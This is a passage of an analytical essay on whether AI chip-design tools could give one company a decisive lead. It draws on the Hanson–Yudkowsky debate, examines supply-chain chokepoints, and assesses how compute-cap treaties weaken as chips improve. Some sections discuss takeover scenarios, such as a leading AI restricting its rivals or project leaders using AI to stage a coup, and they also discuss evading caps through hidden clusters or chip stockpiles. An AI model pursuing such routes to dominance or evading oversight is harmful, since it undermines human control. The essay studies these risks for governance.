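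In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson added that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that they had done almost nothing to improve themselves. AI companies now use their models heavily in their own research, so the claim about self-improvement is out of date. The claim about small gaps has held up better, as the two best general models were only 1.2 points apart in the May 2026 test of Verilog writing described earlier.

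Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree much less about narrow tools than about general AI. Neither thinks better design tools would be enough for one company to outpace the rest of the world. Hanson doubts that any single project will do so, while Yudkowsky expects it only from a system that can automate much of the world's intellectual work.

Yudkowsky discussed molecular nanotechnology as a technology that might give its owner wide power without being a mind. It is a hypothetical kind of factory that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself. Its owner might not need anyone else's energy, materials or machines. But Yudkowsky warned that self-sufficiency comes in degrees, because a machine that makes 99% of itself may still need one expensive chip from somebody else. He also noted that a company with self-copying factories couldn't rule anyone until it had designed weapons or some other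 means of control.

In "Dreams of Autarky", an essay reprinted in the debate, Hanson says that stories of a sudden local takeover assume that progress in a field depends only on advances in that field, and that great progress there is enough to take over the world. The first assumption is false for a chip designer because it depends on its suppliers. The second holds only if the designer can use its chips to build general AI or persuade someone else to share the results.

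### How much a six-month lead is worth

The value of a head start depends on how growth changes over time. Suppose capability doubles every year and one company is six months ahead of another. The leader is then always about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as the follower.

The ratio changes if growth speeds up, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run as software on their own chips. Let s be the speed of the chips and y the total time the researchers have spent thinking, as they experience it. He assumes that chip speed grows exponentially with thinking time, so that s = e^y in suitable units. Because the researchers think at the speed of their chips, their thinking time accumulates at the rate:

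dy/dt = s = e^y

Here t is ordinary calendar time. The solution is:

s = 1 / (C − t)

C is the date at which speed would become infinite, so C − t is the time remaining. Speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Yudkowsky notes that physical limits would stop this before C, and he offers the model as an illustration rather than a forecast.

Suppose two companies follow this curve six months apart. When the follower has twelve months left, the leader has six, so the leader is twice as capable (12/6). When the follower has seven months left, the leader has one and is seven times as capable.

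| Follower's time left | Leader's time left | Leader's advantage on this curve | Leader's advantage with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 months | 3 months | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 1 month | 7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6.5 months | 2 weeks | 13 times | 1.4 times |

At 24 months, the companies are closer together than they would be with yearly doubling. A small gap between competitors is therefore weak evidence that the gap will stay small, so Hanson's 2022 remark supports only limited conclusions. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, a late surge turns a seven-day lead into one large enough for the leading AI to shut down or restrict its competitors.

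The table assumes that growth can keep speeding up. Factories make that unlikely for chips. If every round took at least 26 weeks and doubled performance, a six-month lead would settle at a performance ratio of 2. In a loop that fades, such as data-centre cooling, both companies may approach the same ceiling, and the ratio then falls towards 1.

The follower also has to be unable to copy the leader. In 2013, Yudkowsky noted that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, partly because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. He contrasted this with early humans, who moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes for better brains did not spread to chimpanzees. Chip design is much more like the economies, since competitors buy tools from the same vendors and hire one another's engineers.

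During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described three kinds of technology race. In a smooth race, nobody dominates, even if the competitors share nothing. In a steeper race, a competitor can win by keeping their discoveries to themselves but not if they trade them. In a race with cliffs, one competitor may get the chance to take over no matter what the others agree to share. He classed nanotechnology as a steeper race and AI as a race with cliffs. Chip design looks like a smooth race, given the loop gains estimated so far for chip tools.

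### What a company could do with a chip lead

A company with much better chips than anyone else could keep them for its own use, as UberTool would. But it couldn't sell or rent the chips it kept, and AI developers pay a great deal for compute, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows. Keeping the chips would make sense only if the company could do more with them than its best customer could.

The company would also lose the outside programmers who write software for its chips, find faults in them, and supply the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought good tools needed. With less revenue, it would find it harder to reserve wafers and memory for its next generation of chips.

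If a company with a lead in AI chip design sold its chips, it could use the money to buy shares in AI developers, power stations or political influence. But its customers would then have the compute, and the owners of anything scarce would raise their prices. Gaining dominance through investment would also be slow. Suppose the company owned 1% of the world's wealth and earned 20% a year while everyone else earned 5%. It would need about 34 years to own half. Yudkowsky mentions the investor Warren Buffett, who earned a higher return than the wider economy for decades and became extremely rich but did not take over the world.

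Building general AI is a more direct route, because a general system could help the company enter many industries at once, which was UberTool's goal. But it requires skills that a chip designer may not have, and a newcomer could easily waste its advantage. The company would also be competing with its own customers, who might respond by buying or designing other chips.

### Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Google

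Four companies already have the kind of lead the compounding argument is about, though none got it mainly from AI design tools.

| Company | What it leads in | What it needs from others | Main use of its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and the software for programming them | Wafers, memory, packaging | Sells chips |
| TSMC | Manufacturing the most advanced chips | Lithography machines, customers' designs | Sells manufacturing |
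| ASML | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, with no competitor | Specialist parts such as Zeiss's mirrors, and a few very large customers | Sells machines |
| Google | AI chips for its own data centres, with general models to run on them | Wafers, memory, electricity | Builds and sells general AI |

Nvidia comes closest to having all three choices, since it sells most of its chips, invests in companies such as Ricursive and develops its own general models. Its lead produces large revenues, but also gives rich customers a reason to reduce that lead. Its largest customers include the companies with the best models, and several of them, including OpenAI with Jalapeño, are trying to depend on Nvidia less.

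TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another. They trust it with their designs partly because it doesn't sell chips of its own. If TSMC used its best production lines to build a general AI business, it would be competing with the customers who pay for those lines.

ASML has the most complete monopoly of the four, and it could seriously disrupt the industry by refusing to ship its machines. But it could use this power only to block others, not to train a model, and cutting off a customer as large as TSMC would lose it much of its own income. The Dutch government also restricts its sales and has never licensed it to ship extreme-ultraviolet machines to China.

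In one post, Hanson lists conditions that affect how far the winner of a technology race pulls ahead, and two of them fit the chip industry well. When companies buy inputs from each other, a winner's gains go partly to its suppliers. Companies that own shares in each other also have less to lose if one of the others wins. In 2012 ASML's three biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research, so they had a financial stake in its success as well as a need for its machines.

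Because of these dependencies, a company at a chokepoint can earn large profits without gaining general power. If five companies can each stop the production of an AI chip, none of them can take all the profit or dictate how people use the chip. Each can still charge a high price until its customers find a substitute or a government intervenes.

Google is a harder case, because it already has both the chips and the general models. In a conversation recorded in notes by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson argued that an innovation rarely helps a company outside its own industry. His example was Google, whose software gave it a large advantage in its own business but a small one relative to the world economy. He expected AI to be similarly fragmented, so an insight in one area would not immediately help in all the others.

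Google has since used the money, data centres and staff from its older business to become a leading developer of general AI, so its lead in one field did help it in another. But Google began designing TPUs because it already had a lot of AI to run, which means its history isn't an example of a chip company growing into a general AI company.

Google's TPUs didn't keep rivals away either. Google had been using its own AI chips for about seven years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and OpenAI had trained its models on rented Nvidia processors. The TPUs may have saved Google a great deal of money, and Google might have fallen further behind without them. But a company with no chip business could still compete with it, as one would expect if a chip lead is helpful but not decisive.

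### Who would gain power from a chip loop

All four companies operate in a world where people do most of the research. Forethought considers how power would shift if AI did it instead, and expects the shift to differ between software and chips.

If AI could improve itself through software alone, the leading company would need only the chips it already had to keep improving its AI. The company with the most chips and the best algorithms could improve its AI fastest and, if the process went far enough, might get far ahead of everyone else. Forethought thinks this could concentrate power in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States. It also warns that the project's leaders might use their AI to stage a coup.

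A loop that runs through chip technology needs new chips in every round. The companies that own AI chips and algorithms would still control the AI directly. But suppliers such as TSMC and ASML could slow them down, which would give those suppliers, and the governments of the countries where they operate, indirect influence. If the loop also required robots to build more factories, companies in mining, construction and energy would gain influence too. Forethought thinks countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would then be more likely to play a large part.

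This seems right about the industry today. But a chip loop could still leave power with a handful of companies in five rich countries and exclude most of the world. A company or government might also find ways to stop depending on its suppliers.

One way is to build up a stock of chips first, since suppliers can't stop a company from using the chips it already has. Suppose a company owned 40% of the world's AI chips when its suppliers cut it off. If the world's total doubled every twelve months, roughly the pace Forethought infers from Nvidia's sales, the company's share would fall to 20% after a year and 10% after two. That would ordinarily be a disaster, but a new model takes about three months to train, so the company could go through four rounds of software improvement in the first year. If those improvements were large enough, the cutoff would come too late to stop the company.

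This is more worrying if, as Forethought expects, AI automates software research before chip research. By the time AI-driven improvements in chip design began to compound, one company might already be well ahead in software, and the suppliers would have less power over it than they have over today's developers. But the danger in this case comes from general AI, and better chips matter mainly because they add to the stock of computing power.

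A company could also try to own more of the supply chain. Google already combines chip design, data centres and general models, but it would need its own foundry to replace TSMC, and the foundry would still need ASML's machines. Each step would take years, though Forethought thinks AI might shorten that time.

Doing everything in-house also has a disadvantage. Hanson argues that isolated groups are becoming more capable, but that groups which trade with everyone else remain far more capable. Intel, for example, designed and manufactured its own processors, and its engineers used computers built with them to design the next ones. It led the industry for decades, but in the late 2010s TSMC, which made chips for many different customers, overtook it in manufacturing.

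Governments, unlike companies, can take what they need by force or by law. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a decisive technology with a private company. He was discussing computer copies of human brains, but the argument applies equally well to AI. The United States would not have to use a lead in chips to buy the other things it needs for general AI, because it could order Nvidia and the leading AI developers on its territory to work together.

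Hanson replied that a technology race turns into something like a war if enough people believe it is one. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on races they thought they had to win, and tend to overestimate the advantage of being first. His warning may be good advice, but it doesn't show that governments would hold back. The United States has already restricted exports of chip-design software, and China has taken control of its largest design-software company.

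The supply chain would constrain even a government. The United States could seize chips and data centres at home, but most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. It would need those countries' cooperation to keep making better chips, and they could ask for a share of the results. It would need their cooperation much less if the chips it already had were enough.

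## Limits on general AI when narrow tools keep improving chips

Governments could also use the chip supply chain to limit general AI. Some people who consider general AI dangerous have drafted rules that would cap it and leave narrow systems mostly free. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Compute caps become harder to enforce as chips improve, because a developer needs fewer chips to exceed them. A narrow chip-design tool allowed under such rules could therefore weaken the limits on general AI.

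### Two proposals

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls such systems artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. His chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total compute used to produce a model's output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the rate at which any model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second.

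The essay's *Appendixes* sort AI systems into tiers, mainly by how many of the three properties they have. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as highly intelligent but not general. AlphaChip is similar, so it would probably fall in the tier for systems with one strong property. Google would need no permission to train it, though regulators might ask for evidence of safety before anyone used it. An agent that used a language model to run a whole design project could have all three properties and would then need approval before training.

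The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats all these figures, and a 2026 conference version of the paper keeps the main ones.

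None of these thresholds would affect a tool like AlphaChip. Fine-tuning it for six hours on 16 H100s would use about 3% of 10^22 FLOP.

But another article of the draft treaty restricts the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips", whether by people or AI, and advances in manufacturing them. The same article encourages AI research for specific applications, including materials science. A company could therefore search for new crystals as GNoME did, but might need permission to develop one for use in an AI chip. A technical body set up by the treaty would decide which restricted research to ban and which only to monitor.

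### How the limits age

A cap on the FLOP used in a training run stays the same as chips improve. But a developer with better chips needs fewer of them, less money and less electricity to reach the cap, and so does someone who secretly intends to exceed it.

A limit on the number of chips, or on the power they use, allows more computing as chips improve. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring clusters in "H100-equivalents", so eight chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 16. The amount of computing allowed then stays the same, but the limit applies to smaller and cheaper clusters each year.

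Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year, or 7.3-fold in five years and 54-fold in ten. The table assumes that this growth continues and that chip prices stay the same, so new chips also get 49% faster each year. For power, it uses Google's reported sixfold gain in computing per unit of electricity over five years. It starts from an H100 running at half its top speed with 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume.

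| Measure | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year | 32,000 | 4,400 | 600 |
| Time for 16 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 100 days | 2 weeks |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP on the power 16 H100s use | 2 years | 4 months | 20 days |
| Chips that equal 16 H100s | 16 | about 2 | less than 1 |
| Price of computing power equal to 16 H100s | $500,000 | $68,000 | $9,300 |

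The fewer chips it takes to reach 10^27 FLOP, the easier it would be to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 could be very hard to find. A secret project to reach Aguirre's cap within a year would be fairly easy to find at first, but perhaps not ten years later.

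If a treaty let anyone keep 16 chips of any kind without inspection, their owner could break the 10^24 limit in two weeks by the end of the decade. A limit in H100-equivalents would prevent that, but it would affect many more people as chips improve. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that much computing power, but if chip performance grows 49% a year, a single chip would match 16 H100s after about seven years.

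Aguirre wants closer supervision of clusters that can do 10^18 FLOP per second. He acknowledges that faster hardware would bring smaller clusters, and eventually even single processors, under his rules. He estimates that reaching that speed takes about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, though part of that tenfold difference probably comes from counting less precise arithmetic for the B200s.

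Numerical precision also complicates the treaty's H100-equivalent, a unit that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that processes twice as many numbers per second, each half as long, therefore counts the same. If developers learned to train models well with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, a cluster at the limit could reach 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two.

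Both proposals allow officials to lower the caps to make up for better chips. But a lower cap would restrict more harmless work, and monitoring might eventually have to include home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

### How much narrow tools would add

Most of this ageing would happen even without AI design tools. A one-time 10% improvement in chips from such a tool would bring every change in the table forward by about three months. If AI tools raised annual growth from 49% to 55%, the limits would age as much in nine years as they otherwise would in ten. Only a much stronger loop would make a large difference. For example, if tools doubled the pace of progress, ten years of ageing would take five.

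Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a compute cap than better chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year. Models trained at the cap would therefore keep getting more capable. Combined with a 49% annual improvement in chips, algorithmic progress at that rate would cut the cost of a given capability about 4.5-fold a year. Chips would account for only about a quarter of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

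The draft treaty also restricts research on algorithms. If that restriction worked, better chips would become the main remaining way to make powerful AI cheaper, and chip-design tools would deserve more attention from inspectors than they do now.

### Exempting chip-design AI as narrow

Governments could exempt chip-design tools from the limits, as they would other narrow AI. This would be simple, and the evidence so far supports it, since the measured gains are small and a layout tool can't do anything dangerous by itself. But an exemption would leave regulators unable to respond if a company combined many narrow tools into a strong feedback loop.

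Regulators could deal with this by making the exemption conditional. Aguirre already suggests stricter treatment for an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it is narrow and can't act on its own, because its use is so risky. Regulators could treat a chip-design tool the same way if its measured gains exceeded some level.

The exemption would also need careful wording. If a law exempted all AI "for chip design", a company could train a powerful general model and describe it as a design tool. This is a realistic concern because general models already do much of the AI work in the early stages of chip design. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one built and trained to do a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. That definition would cover AlphaChip but probably not a language model such as GPT-Synopsys.

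### Restricting chip design as an input to general AI

Scher and colleagues would restrict chip design because more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. MIRI also warns that better hardware makes it easier to train a dangerous AI. These are sensible reasons, but the restriction would be expensive.

Faster and cheaper chips benefit most people who use computers, including the medical researchers and climate scientists whose work the draft treaty encourages. Banning a tool that improved performance per dollar by 10% could cost the four largest technology companies some $70 billion at their 2026 spending, but it would delay the weakening of the caps by only about three months. The loss would be smaller under a strict treaty, since companies that couldn't train large models would buy fewer AI chips.

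A ban on AI design tools would also not stop most progress in chips, because engineers improved chips for decades with ordinary EDA software and could continue to do so. The same layout tools also work on chips for phones and cars, so restricting them would affect products unrelated to general AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

Banning every improvement to AI chips would slow progress more, but governments would have to watch a much larger industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while the relevant hardware companies have around a million employees. To reduce the cost, they suggest monitoring chip manufacturers instead of individual engineers. The American limits on exports of chip design software in 2025 were too brief to show how a long restriction would work.

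The case for restricting chip design depends heavily on how long governments want to hold general AI back. For a few years, they could probably adjust the limits as chips improved. But Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last decades. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year for 20 years, computing power equal to 16 H100s would cost less than $200, and no inspector could keep track of everyone who owned that much. Physical limits might slow chip progress before then, but a treaty meant to last decades can't safely count on that. The treaty would have to slow chip progress as a whole, and banning AI design tools would achieve only a small part of that.

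### Leaving design free and controlling manufacture

A better chip design adds no compute until a factory makes the chip, so governments could leave design unrestricted and control production instead. The draft treaty already provides for much of this. Inspectors would monitor the production of memory and processors, then track each AI chip until it was installed in a declared facility. The United States and China would both have to agree to sales of chip-making equipment.

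The treaty would also let the two countries limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If they capped the number of chips, the computing power of a year's production would still grow about sevenfold in five years at the rate used in the table. A cap on the chips' total performance would work better. If they allowed ten million H100-equivalents a year and a new tool made each chip 10% faster, factories would make 9.1 million chips instead of ten million. Buyers could save money and electricity, but the world's total computing power would grow no faster than before. For tools that improve chips by a few percent, this seems better than a ban, because people would keep most of the benefit.

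Aguirre would add locks to the chips. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. Every new generation of chips would come with the lock, so this control might stay effective for longer than a search for hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues think locks secure enough to resist a capable government could take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely mainly on inspectors inside the data centres.

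Controlling chip manufacturing has weaknesses too. As designs improved, each smuggled chip would provide more computing power. Better designs might let older factories make useful AI chips, which would give inspectors many more sites to watch. China is already developing its own supply chain. Factory controls also can't stop software such as AlphaEvolve from getting more out of existing chips.

Chip companies could also improve features that the limit doesn't measure. An H100-equivalent measures calculating power but not memory speed, which Scher and colleagues consider less important. But faster memory can help more than extra calculating power in a chip that runs language models. If a treaty limited only calculating power, companies would have good reason to use their design tools to improve memory, and the technical body would have to keep revising the unit.
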